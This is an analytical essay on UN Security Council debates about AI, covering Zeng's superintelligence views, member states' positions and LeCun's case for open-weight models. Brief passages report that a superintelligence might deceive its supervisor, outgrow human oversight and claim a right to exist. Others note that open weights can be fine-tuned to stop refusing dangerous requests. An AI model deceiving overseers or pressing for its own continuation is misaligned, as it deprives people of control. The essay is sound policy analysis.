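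His long-term argument assumes that somebody will build a superintelligence, that people will be unable to control it, and that it would harm them unless it had a reason not to. He has defended the last assumption with comparisons to animals. In a 2024 interview, he said that such an AI would see humans as humans see ants. The interview is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that warns about superintelligence. Ants are still enormously numerous, though, even though people do little to protect them. The gorilla comparison, which Zeng and his co-authors borrow from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is better. Humans have endangered gorillas largely by hunting them and clearing their forests, without wishing to exterminate the species. This shows that indifference can do terrible damage, but not how likely that is with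 AI.

At the end of April 2026, Zeng spoke at a public meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened in Washington. MIRI quotes him as saying that there is neither scientific evidence nor "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk. This is a strong reason not to build superintelligence yet, since those who want to take the risk should bear the burden of proof. It does not show that catastrophe is probable, and LeCun told the Council in 2024 that he saw no existential risk in the AI of that time.

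Zeng also gave no basis for his estimate that a solution might take decades. If the estimate is right, a superintelligence could well arrive before anyone knows how to live with it. By February 2026 he had concluded, as he told his interviewer, that it was better to slow down and lay a solid foundation for safety.

### Giving a superintelligence reasons

The 2025 paper covers much of what Zeng had no time to explain to the Council. Developers commonly shape a model's behaviour through human feedback. People rate its answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Zeng and colleagues expect this to fail with a superintelligence, because people could no longer judge its answers well enough. Some researchers hope to use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Zeng and colleagues object that the stronger system might deceive its supervisor, or see no reason to keep learning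 from it.

The paper's own proposal combines outside control with inner motives. Humans would keep the ultimate decision, with the help of automated tools that find and correct differences between an AI's values and theirs. Developers would also try to give AI a sense of self, including an awareness of how its actions affect others. They would then add the ability to infer what people think and want, and finally empathy. Zeng and his co-authors model this on mammals, whose morality they trace to care for their young. They want developers to begin while people can still control AI, much as parents teach a child.

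In 2023 Zeng had complained that chatbots falsely claimed to have an "I". Two years later he wanted to build an AI that had one. The two positions are consistent, but the second may be dangerous because an AI with a self might have interests that conflict with human interests. He and his co-authors expect superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They acknowledge that an AI that is good at reading people could use this skill to deceive them, and they rely on human oversight to prevent it. But they also expect a superintelligence to outgrow oversight, so their approach depends mostly on the empathy it acquired earlier. The evidence for that empathy consists of early studies in which AI agents put others' interests before their own.

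Humans would have to change as well. In his briefing, Zeng had said that people might need to treat each other, other species and the environment differently. The paper gives his reason. He believes that a superintelligence will learn how to treat weaker beings partly from how humans treat them. The paper's principles for humans include respect for life and for the privacy of AI. He and his co-authors think that if both sides adapted, a superintelligence would have "good reasons" to live in harmony with people, though they offer no guarantee.

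That is at least an answer to the question he left with the Council, but it only works for a machine that responds to reasons. The World Internet Conference defines superintelligence by performance alone. A system could meet that definition without consciousness or a self, and it would then have no better nature for Zeng to appeal to.

Zeng has also continued to do more conventional safety work. He was a corresponding author of *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating the risks of frontier AI. Clark had asked governments to fund similar work.

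### Zeng's posts at the UN and in China

Zeng held his views on extinction before Britain invited him. By the time of the briefing, he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, both from spring 2023. In October 2023, three months after the briefing, Guterres appointed him to a new 39-member UN advisory body on AI, Reuters reported.

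Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists his other posts on AI ethics expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and on two Chinese bodies: the national committee on governing new-generation AI and the AI subcommittee of the national ethics committee for science and technology. He is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and helps lead the China AI Safety & Development Association, founded in February 2025. HCSS's *GC REAIM Commissioner* lists him as a senior fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and a member of an international commission on responsible military AI.

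These posts make his "personal view" somewhat harder to interpret, because he advises the Chinese government and has publicly promoted its Global AI Governance Initiative. His statement to the Council that the UN must play a central role in governing AI was also close to Chinese policy. His warning about extinction looks more independent. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that only in November 2026 did *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, publish what one analyst considered the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Zeng had called for slowing down nine months earlier, but the journal did not.

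### A working group of experts

In July 2023, Zeng suggested that the Council "consider the possibility of establishing a working group on AI for peace and ...", without expecting the Council to solve anything that month. The group would study near-term and long-term challenges and help members with their decisions. He expected experts to work more flexibly and scientifically than diplomats, and to agree more easily because they would approach the subject from a technical point of view.

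He did not say who would appoint these experts or what powers they would have. The Council already had working groups, such as those on peacekeeping and on children in armed conflict, but they consisted of member states' diplomats. The group he described was closer to the panels of specialists who monitor sanctions for the Council.

His later work offers some support for his optimism. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead the World Internet Conference's safety programme, which published their joint report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* in 2025 and another in 2026. At the Washington meeting, two Chinese and two Western-based scholars agreed that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and that governments were doing too little about it, according to Tsinghua University's I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on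 Capitol Hill* (2026). But people who accept an invitation to speak about existential risk are more likely to take it seriously than the field as a whole. Zeng's 2026 report also leaves out military uses of AI. The stated reason is the focus of the research, but the omission may also have made agreement easier, and a group working for the Security Council could not have avoided the subject.

Zeng seems to have lowered his ambitions. In his November 2025 lecture, he said that global governance of AI was at risk of failure and recommended agreeing on specific solutions, such as technical standards for protecting privacy, rather than on a single global system. In the 2026 report, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Experts from rival states could probably agree on a common form for reporting them, or on how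 many targets an operator can review in a minute, long before they agreed on whether superintelligence threatens humanity.

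## How member states answered in July 2023

After Zeng, all fifteen members of the Council spoke. Britain, Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates had sent ministers, and diplomats posted to New York represented the rest. The meeting lasted two hours and ten minutes. Brazil's ambassador said he had used ChatGPT to write his opening paragraph, while Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said only humans had worked on his speech. Members were responding to Secretary-General António Guterres as well as the two briefers, because he had opened the meeting with the most ambitious proposal of the day.

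### Guterres's call for a new UN body

Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern AI. The entity would gather expertise that governments lacked, help countries benefit from AI while reducing the risks, and run any monitoring system they agreed on. He named three organisations as possible models. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for national aviation authorities to apply. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research and has no enforcement powers. A government could accept a panel that reviews research but still refuse to admit inspectors.

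Guterres did not choose between these models, but two of the difficulties he listed count against nuclear-style inspection. He said that powerful AI models were already widely available to the public, and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world leaving very little trace. Nuclear inspectors rely on accounting for physical stocks, so AI inspectors would need something else to count, such as the specialised chips that developers use to train large models. He also said that private companies led AI development to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. An agency that dealt only with governments might therefore miss much of the important work. The panel of forty experts that the General Assembly agreed on in August 2025, described in Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), is closest to the climate model.

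As a first step, Guterres was convening an advisory board to report on the options by the end of 2023. He also announced recommendations from *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper he was about to publish. They called on governments to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control, write national AI strategies, negotiate norms for military AI and agree on a global framework for overseeing the use of AI in counter-terrorism. He separately urged governments to accept that humans should never give up control of nuclear weapons. Most of this was work for all UN members. He asked the Council itself to "exercise leadership" towards common measures for transparency, accountability and oversight, leaving its members to decide what that leadership would involve.

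None of the fifteen members expressly endorsed the new entity. Gabon probably came closest, since it wanted the UN to develop a regulatory framework with control mechanisms. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study, but he did not commit his government to any of them. Ecuador, France and Ghana praised the *New Agenda for Peace* without mentioning the entity. Russia said it opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI", which would rule out an international inspectorate but perhaps not a research panel. The principle on nuclear weapons drew little more support, although Zeng had just made the same point. Ecuador shared Guterres's concern and Brazil warned against linking AI to nuclear weapons, but none of the five permanent members, all nuclear powers, took up the principle.

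### Where the fifteen members stood

Members disagreed on whether the Council had a role in dealing with AI and whether the world needed new binding rules. The table sorts their positions, based on the Council's verbatim record. "Not stated" means the speaker discussed AI or the UN in general without giving the Council a task.

| Member | Role for the Council | New international rules |
|---|---|---|
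| Albania | Yes: promote standards and assess risks | Update existing rules and add safeguards |
| Brazil | Limited: respond to incidents | Norms on autonomous weapons |
| China | Yes: study AI in conflicts | Principles and standards based on broad consensus |
| Ecuador | Yes: must not neglect AI in conflict | A legally binding framework for AI |
| France | Not stated | A framework for autonomous weapons |
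| Gabon | Not stated | A UN regulatory framework, legal force unspecified |
| Ghana | Limited: digital tools for peacekeeping | Principles and frameworks agreed by all UN members |
| Japan | Yes: use AI in its own work | Rules on autonomous weapons through the Geneva talks |
| Malta | Yes: anticipate and address threats | Common standards and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Mozambique | Not stated | A treaty if credible evidence of existential risk emerges |
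| Russia | Doubtful | Only agreements between sovereign states |
| Switzerland | Yes: monitor AI and anticipate risks | A common framework, with prohibitions on autonomous weapons |
| United Arab Emirates | Not stated | Commonly agreed rules that remain flexible |
| United Kingdom | Yes: AI will affect the Council's work | Four principles, no treaty proposed |
| United States | Yes: discuss AI and when to act on misuse | A voluntary declaration on military AI |

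Ten members saw some role for the Council, though Brazil and Ghana saw only a limited one, and the roles they described differed widely. Japan mostly wanted the Council to make its own decisions more efficiently, while the United States wanted to discuss when and how it should act against governments or armed groups that misused AI. Only Ecuador called unconditionally for binding law on AI in general. More members supported new rules on autonomous weapons, presumably because governments had been negotiating about these weapons in Geneva for years and already had positions.

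Members agreed most readily on using AI in the UN's own peace work. Japan wanted it to help monitor sanctions, and Gabon thought it could improve early warnings of conflict, provided that local people learned to use the tools before foreign troops left. Switzerland reported that the Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich was building an analysis tool for the UN's crisis centre. Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, gave AI generous credit when he said that using it to gauge Libyans' reactions to policies had helped bring peace, citing Libya's better ranking in the 2022 Global Peace Index.

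### Principles, voluntary promises and binding law

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, offered four "irreducible principles". AI should be open, meaning that it supports freedom and democracy; responsible, meaning consistent with the rule of law and human rights; secure, meaning safe and predictable by design; and resilient, so that the public could trust it and critical systems were protected. He did not ask the Council to adopt these principles, and China would have had obvious difficulty with the first. He expected decisions to come from the summit that Britain was to host in the autumn, where leaders would consider how coordinated action could reduce the risks of AI. A demand for binding global law would also have fitted poorly with British policy at home, since the government's white paper, as PassBlue had reported, suggested applying existing regulations in each industry.

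The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, promoted a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that his government had launched in The Hague in February. Under the declaration, human commanders remain answerable for what military AI does, and governments try to limit accidents and unintended bias. The declaration is political and doesn't legally bind the states that endorse it. The domestic measures he cited, a White House meeting with AI companies and guidelines for managing risk, were also voluntary. He was much firmer about repression, telling the Council that "No Member State should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people."

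Zhang said that humankind must have "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". He was asking for a way to stop AI in an emergency, which differs from the pause in development that Zeng had supported that spring. Zhang did not say whether a company, its government or an international body should press the button. He probably had national governments in mind, because he wanted countries to be able to govern AI according to their national conditions.

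He also accused "certain developed countries" of forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological progress of others. He did not name the countries, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Japan and Britain both spoke approvingly of AI talks in the Group of Seven, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. China and the United States, which had the world's strongest AI industries, each seem to have used part of their speeches to criticise the other. Any binding agreement between them would have to settle what a government may do to its own citizens with AI and whether one country may deny another the means to build it.

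Omran Sharaf, speaking for the United Arab Emirates, wanted governments to agree on rules "before it is too late", including ways to prevent AI tools from promoting hatred and disinformation. He also warned against overregulation, because emerging economies needed room to develop their own AI. These aims are compatible if the rules are few and target particular harms, but they would be much harder to reconcile if every new AI developer had to obtain a licence.

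Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, said that ethical principles and responsible behaviour were "indispensable but not sufficient". He called for a legally binding international framework and for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons wherever humans could not keep sufficient control. He did not say what the wider framework should require. Still, a weakness of voluntary commitments is that the governments most likely to misuse AI have the least reason to make or keep them.

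Mozambique took a position between these two camps. Its deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, it would be crucial to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. The UN's press release from that day, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits the condition and reports that Mozambique noted "credible evidence" of a real risk. A reader could therefore think that Mozambique had accepted Zeng's warning, but Gonçalves had only said what should happen if credible evidence emerged.

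His condition is reasonable, since states should not negotiate a burdensome treaty about an imaginary danger. But he did not say how strong the evidence had to be or who would judge it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and Gonçalves himself said that AI was advancing so fast that people might no longer be able to control it safely. A state that waits for convincing evidence might get it too late to act. An international scientific body like the one Guterres had in mind could at least have told governments how close the evidence was to meeting the condition.

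Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, agreed that states should lead AI regulation, but he meant each state within its own borders. He rejected attempts by any country to impose its norms on others and accepted universal agreements only if sovereign states negotiated them as equals. He offered as Russia's contribution a nonbinding code of ethics that the country's major technology companies had drawn up.

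### Whether the Council was the right place

On the eve of the meeting, Security Council Report predicted that members would disagree about whether AI was a matter for the Council. The case in favour starts with the Council's responsibility for peace and security under the Charter. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that the Charter is widely understood to cover threats to peace whatever technology is involved. The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that the rules on the use of force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". The Council has also interpreted threats to peace broadly, and in 2014 it counted the Ebola outbreak in Africa as one. By the same reasoning, an epidemic that terrorists started with the help of AI could also qualify.

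AI was also affecting the Council's existing work. In her concept note, Woodward cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their missions and threatened their safety. France's ambassador pointed to disinformation campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic, which both had UN peacekeepers, and warned that generative AI would make such campaigns cheap to run on a mass scale.

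Malta and Switzerland wanted the Council to look ahead. The dangers of a new technology may become clear only after it is widely used, when they are harder to contain. Without earlier discussions, diplomats would have to learn about AI during a crisis. The Council could also bind all member states, as it did in 2004 when it required them to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, whereas the General Assembly can only recommend such a measure.

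That power is also the best reason to keep AI regulation out of the Council. Fifteen governments would make rules that the other 178 UN members had to obey without a vote. Agyeman argued that the process should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because all UN members had an equal stake in how AI developed. He added that it would be difficult to limit AI without a global consensus. The veto makes the imbalance worse, because the United States and China could block any rule that burdened their own developers.

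Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, made a different objection. He thought it was premature to see AI "primarily through a lens of international peace and security", because developers had created it mostly for civilian purposes and he expected its peaceful uses to affect society most. Treating a subject as a security threat tends to favour secrecy and restriction, and could push aside questions such as who gets access to AI in medicine or education. França Danese thought the General Assembly was the best forum for a structured, long-term discussion because every state belongs to it.

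Russia argued that the Council would be duplicating existing work. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, and a General Assembly working group open to all states was dealing with information security. Duplication can be a problem. From 2019 to 2021 the UN ran two groups on information security with broadly similar mandates, and according to Security Council Report, making their work coherent became an objective in itself. But Russia had proposed one of those groups. Its objection was also weaker for AI than for cyberattacks, because no long-standing intergovernmental process dealt with AI's effects on peace and security as a whole. Neither forum Polyanskiy named was an obvious place to discuss risks such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon.

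Polyanskiy went further than Brazil or Ghana and doubted that AI had much connection to peace. He said that the British concept note contained no concrete arguments for one. The note contained more assertion than argument about the Council's role, but the survey of peacekeepers was concrete enough. He said he had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace and security, and it had replied that AI could pose certain threats, listing cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Polyanskiy then called attempts to establish a generic connection "somewhat artificial" and said that artificial intelligence agreed with him, although the answer he had just read out contradicted this. Later in the speech he accused Western governments and companies of using AI to spread disinformation, which is one way AI could affect international security.

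The other members' positions were closer than the dispute suggests. Brazil accepted that the Council should stay vigilant and respond to incidents involving AI. Switzerland, which favoured an active Council, wanted it to follow the General Assembly's lead on the legal framework. Both could probably have accepted the General Assembly developing general rules while the Council dealt with particular threats.

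The UN's work on small arms developed in roughly this way. The Netherlands convened the Council's first debate on them in 1999, and two years later a UN conference open to all states agreed on a programme against the illicit trade. The Council contributed through arms embargoes and instructions to peacekeepers, but it did not adopt a general resolution on small arms until 2013. That is an encouraging precedent for dividing the work, though fourteen years would be a very long time to wait for a resolution on AI.

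The Council would find it difficult even to respond to incidents if the suspect were a permanent member. In March 2020 Britain, Estonia and the United States raised a large cyberattack on Georgia in a closed Council discussion and afterwards publicly blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denied the accusation, and the Council took no action. An attack involving AI could easily end the same way.

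Ghana's objection that a small body should not legislate for everyone seems to me the strongest of those raised, but it applies to making rules. Britain had proposed only a discussion, which took nothing away from the General Assembly. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, written in early 2026, still found UN member states divided over whether the Council should play any role in governing AI.

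### What members took from Clark and Zeng

Seven members thanked Clark and Zeng by name: Brazil, China, France, Gabon, Ghana, Switzerland and the United States. Only Switzerland credited each of them with a particular argument. Its ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, cited Clark in calling for a common framework that would include governments, businesses, civil society and researchers. She then quoted Zeng's statement that "AI should never, ever pretend to be human". She had opened her speech with a line from a humanoid robot called Ameca that began "I believe", the kind of phrase Zeng had objected to.

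The next table covers nine of the briefers' main points. Members attributed three of them to Clark, Zeng or the briefers in general. Russia made one of those attributions while criticizing the meeting.

| Point made by a briefer | Members who credited it | Members who said something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Companies alone should not direct AI (Clark) | Switzerland | Russia |
| Governments must be able to test AI (Clark) | None | China, in part |
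| People do not yet understand AI well (Clark) | Russia, as a reason to doubt the choice of forum | Albania, Brazil, Mozambique |
| AI must never pretend to be human (Zeng) | Switzerland | None |
| Humans must control AI-enabled weapons (Zeng) | None | Brazil, China, Ecuador, Ghana, Malta, United States |
| Humans must decide on using nuclear weapons (Zeng) | None | Brazil and Ecuador, in part |
| AI could cause human extinction (Zeng) | None | Ecuador and Mozambique, more cautiously |
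| The UN must have a central role (Zeng) | None | Brazil, China, France, Gabon |
| The Council should consider a working group on AI (Zeng) | None | None |

The similarities are weak evidence of influence, because delegations usually prepare their speeches before a meeting. Human control of weapons, for instance, was already a familiar demand, and França Danese supported it by quoting a principle governments had agreed in Geneva in 2019. The omissions are more informative, especially about the response to Clark's briefing. Nobody responded to his statement that there were no standards for testing frontier AI or offered to build the capacity he wanted. Zhang called for stronger evaluation of AI throughout its life cycle, without saying who should carry it out. Polyanskiy wanted developers to assess the risks of their own systems regularly, which would have left governments as dependent on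 companies as Clark feared. Cleverly did not mention testing in his national statement, although Britain set up a testing institute later that year.

Russia's view of corporate power was oddly close to what Clark had told the Council. Polyanskiy said that digital technology was concentrating wealth in a shrinking group of companies and elites, and that governments had consistently lagged behind the private sector and had to reverse the trend. He drew on UN reports about digital inequality and put the combined wealth of technology billionaires at $2.1 trillion in 2022, so he had almost certainly prepared the argument before the meeting.

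No member repeated Zeng's word "extinction". Pérez Loose came nearest when he described what researchers call the alignment problem, the question of how to make AI serve people "rather than destroy us". He compared it to the questions that had troubled Einstein and Oppenheimer. Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, described those who warned of risks to civilisation as "more alarmist", though he thought AI posed grave security challenges for which the world was poorly prepared. Zhang said people must prevent AI from running away "like a wild horse". He wanted to avoid risks beyond human control but did not suggest that humans might die out.

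Polyanskiy, who spoke last, used the briefers' remarks more pointedly than any other speaker. He concluded from them that AI was at an early stage, with far more unknowns than knowns, so it was "not obvious" to him why the Security Council was discussing it. He wanted specialists to identify the risks first, in other forums, and expected this to take years. He could draw on the briefings for this argument, since Clark had stressed how little developers understood their own systems and Zeng did not expect the Council to solve the problem that day.

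Britain had mostly asked the Council to hear from experts, and ignorance is a poor reason to avoid that, even though it is a good reason to postpone detailed rules that might regulate the wrong thing. Other members were just as uncertain but reached different conclusions. Hoxha noted that even the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand their outputs, and he wanted safeguards and clear lines of responsibility. França Danese called the briefing a good start. He thought people could not even be sure what they didn't know, so the discussion should include as many views as possible.

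No member state answered Zeng's suggestion that the Council consider a working group on AI. Brazil, Ghana, Malta and Russia mentioned a working group, but they all meant the General Assembly's group on information security. China came closest to Zeng's idea when Zhang said that the Council "could conduct in-depth studies" of how AI affects conflicts. He did not say who would conduct them, and he did not connect the idea to Zeng. The silence was not necessarily a rejection, because diplomats without instructions on the proposal could hardly commit their governments on the spot. In 2026, however, *Aware but Unwired*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, concluded that the permanent members still lacked the consensus needed to create a dedicated body on AI under the Council.

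## Yann LeCun in December 2024: open models and no present existential risk

LeCun was much more optimistic than Clark or Zeng had been seventeen months earlier. He told the Council that AI would amplify human intelligence, speed up science and medicine, and perhaps bring "a new period of enlightenment for humankind". He stressed the danger that a handful of companies would control people's information. Clark had also worried about such companies and wanted governments to test their products, while LeCun wanted governments to help build an alternative.

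### From AI assistants to a shared model

According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, LeCun began by predicting that within a decade everyone would have a staff of AI assistants, which they would consult through smartphones and smart glasses. He expected all digital information to eventually reach people through AI. He said assistants that knew only a few languages and cultures would serve most of the world badly, so he wanted many different ones, representing all cultures and value systems.

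Developers build such assistants by first training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that learns from an enormous body of text and other material. They or others then fine-tune it, training it a little further for a particular use. A health ministry, for example, could fine-tune an existing model to answer patients' questions in Swahili at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. LeCun therefore said that foundation models had to be free and open source, so that anyone could adapt them, and trained jointly by data centres around the world on cultural material in every language.

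LeCun ended with two requests for international cooperation. The first was to collect this material, provide supercomputers in several regions and agree on a way to train "a free and open universal foundation model". The second was to unify regulation so that it did not hinder open models.

In June 2026 LeCun repeated the argument in a speech at UN headquarters, remarking that it "didn't go very far" the first time (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He added that every AI system is biased, so people need a variety of assistants just as they need a variety of newspapers. This improves the argument, because it no longer depends on companies behaving badly. It does not quite show that the models must be open, since competing companies could sell adaptable closed ones. But a foreign supplier can cut off a government's access or change the terms at any time,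 whereas the government can keep running a model it has downloaded.

LeCun said little about peace. He thought AI would contribute to it by spreading knowledge and powering economic growth, and he compared its likely effect to that of the printing press. Printing also spread the pamphlets of the Reformation, and Europeans fought over religion for more than a century afterwards.

### Does infrastructure software always become open?

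LeCun told the Council that open models would inevitably dominate because infrastructure software "always" ends up open source. He cited the software of the internet and mobile networks, which he called "entirely" open source. Expanding on this argument in June 2026, he said that in the late 1990s anyone who wanted to run a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, he said, cheap hardware running open-source software had wiped these products out.

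He is right about web servers, most of which run the open-source system Linux, but "entirely" is wrong. Apple keeps much of the iPhone's software closed, an exception LeCun mentioned in June, and companies such as Cisco and Ericsson sell proprietary software for network equipment. Amazon and Microsoft rent out closed cloud services that run largely on Linux. AI could easily develop the same way, with a few companies controlling the services people use, built on open models.

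Developing a foundation model also differs from writing software. Thousands of people can improve Linux a few lines at a time, and each improvement is useful at once. A foundation model comes from a training run that occupies a huge number of chips for weeks or months, and outsiders cannot repair a flaw by correcting one line. So an open model usually exists because one rich organisation, which can change its mind, decided to give it away.

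### Llama's licence and Meta's interest

LeCun's main example was Llama, Meta's family of models. He said that Llama models had been downloaded 650 million times since mid-2023 and that developers had published 85,000 models derived from them. The download count may include repeated downloads of the same model by one developer or automated system.

LeCun did not mention what Meta gained from releasing open models. The company earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving away a product that OpenAI and Google sell. Nolan (2026) points out in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry even while its rivals earned more from their closed models. Meta also sells smart glasses with an AI assistant, and regulation that spared open models would have helped the company directly. In LeCun's defence, he has made the same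 case since leaving Meta. He also says he tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important role in a jointly trained model, but that this "didn't quite fly". His first request to the Council therefore went beyond his employer's policy.

LeCun called Llama open source, a label many people disputed. Under the traditional definition, anyone may use open-source software for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains this definition, rejected Meta's use of the term in 2023. Llama 2's licence prohibited some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) describes Llama 2 as "never open source but open innovation".

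Models like these are more exactly called "open-weight," because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, or weights. A small company or a ministry could still adapt Llama for free, which is most of what LeCun's argument requires. But he had asked for a common resource, and Meta alone set Llama's terms and decided whether to make another version.

### Meta's change of course

Meta soon made use of that freedom. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept it proprietary. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it "a clean break" from Llama, but also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised new open models. He partly kept that promise:

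| Date | Meta's release | Can anyone download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| From February 2023 | Llama models | Yes, under Meta's licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, small models for laptops | Yes |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder, Meta's new frontier models | No |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes, with commercial limits |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but can run on two powerful desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Its licence is again restrictive. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that a company offering the model in its products needs a separate agreement if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted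 uses, which in Lambert's view is enough to disqualify the model as open source in the strict sense. Meta is releasing open weights again, but it has not resumed a policy of opening its best models.

Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese models better than the best Western one before Meta and the American company Reflection announced theirs in October. Muse Spark Open still trails GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models released in the summer.

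Estimates differ on how far Chinese models lag behind the leading closed American models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a figure from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In November 2026, the Vietnamese news report *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn*, from VnExpress, described new tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that suggest the gap may be larger than previously estimated.

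Developers nevertheless use Chinese models heavily. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed about 53% of all text on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). LeCun's forecast that open models will dominate looks fairly good for cheap, everyday use, but so far wrong for the most capable systems. Open models have also done little for cultural diversity. A country that wants its own assistant has more models to choose from than in 2024, but nearly all the good ones come from China or the United States.

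### An attempt at joint training

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and became chief science adviser to the AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations. In April 2026 the Alliance launched Project Tapestry, an attempt to build the shared model he had described to the Council. In a statement in the Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, he says that a few companies and regions still make the design decisions behind open-weight models, while "most of the world downloads the result". That criticism applies to Llama, his main example in 2024.

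Tapestry's participants each train a copy of the model on their own data and computers. They then exchange the updated weights, merge them and continue training from the merged version, so the data never leave their owners. In September 2026 the AI Alliance published its first results, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The method worked, and sites could keep training when a partner lost its connection. But halving the number of merges, with the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Such imbalances are a problem for Tapestry because it is meant to include countries with very unequal computing power.

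Another result bears on LeCun's case for open models. Further training on cultural material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. A national assistant built this way might give survey answers that reflect local values but otherwise behave much like the foreign model it was built from. These are early experiments, and the project plans to work on this gap next. It hopes to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the computers, data and money.

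### The security of open models

LeCun told the Council that foundation models must go through rigorous testing, including deliberate attacks by testers. He added that open-source platforms had historically been more secure than proprietary ones. This makes sense for ordinary software, since anyone can read the code, find a flaw and publish a correction, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way.

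An open-weight developer also cannot recall a model after release or cut off a customer who misuses it. LeCun's whole argument depends on models being easy to fine-tune, but that makes this problem worse, because a criminal can train the same model a ministry would adapt to speak Swahili to stop refusing dangerous requests. Meta acknowledges that open weights need special care and gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for that reason. It also recommends that users add their own safeguards, but a malicious user will not add them.

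In his June 2026 speech, LeCun called the dangers "very widely overstated". He compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". The comparison works better for a chatbot that supplies information than for an AI agent that can carry out a task itself. But closed models also offer incomplete protection, since the UK AI Security Institute could bypass their safeguards. The case for open models is probably strongest for models some way behind the frontier. These older models can still give health advice in neglected languages, and governments have had time to find out what harm they can do.

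### Whether AI can reason and plan

LeCun said that current AI did not understand the real world, had no persistent memory and could not "really reason or plan". He was describing the systems of 2024, so later systems cannot prove that he was wrong at the time. His claim about reasoning was debatable even then, because in September 2024 OpenAI had released a model that worked through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI announced a much stronger successor, o3, the day after he spoke.

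By late 2026 the description was out of date. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that a computer checked the proof and that a mathematician accuses OpenAI of using his method, which the company denies. In October, OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 of about 4,000 mathematical problems it had given to a model, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

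AI can also carry out long software projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how AI translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in eleven days, with one engineer supervising. It is hard to see how a system could do this without some form of planning.

LeCun has since narrowed his claim. In June 2026 he said that language models were "only smart in two areas", coding and mathematics, where they could invent new things "a little bit". He said these areas were special because people reason about them in symbols, which language models handle well, and because a computer can check whether a program or proof is correct. The second reason is a good explanation for the fast progress there, since developers can reward a model for every correct answer without asking a human. But "a little bit" understates what the models have done,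 which includes solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

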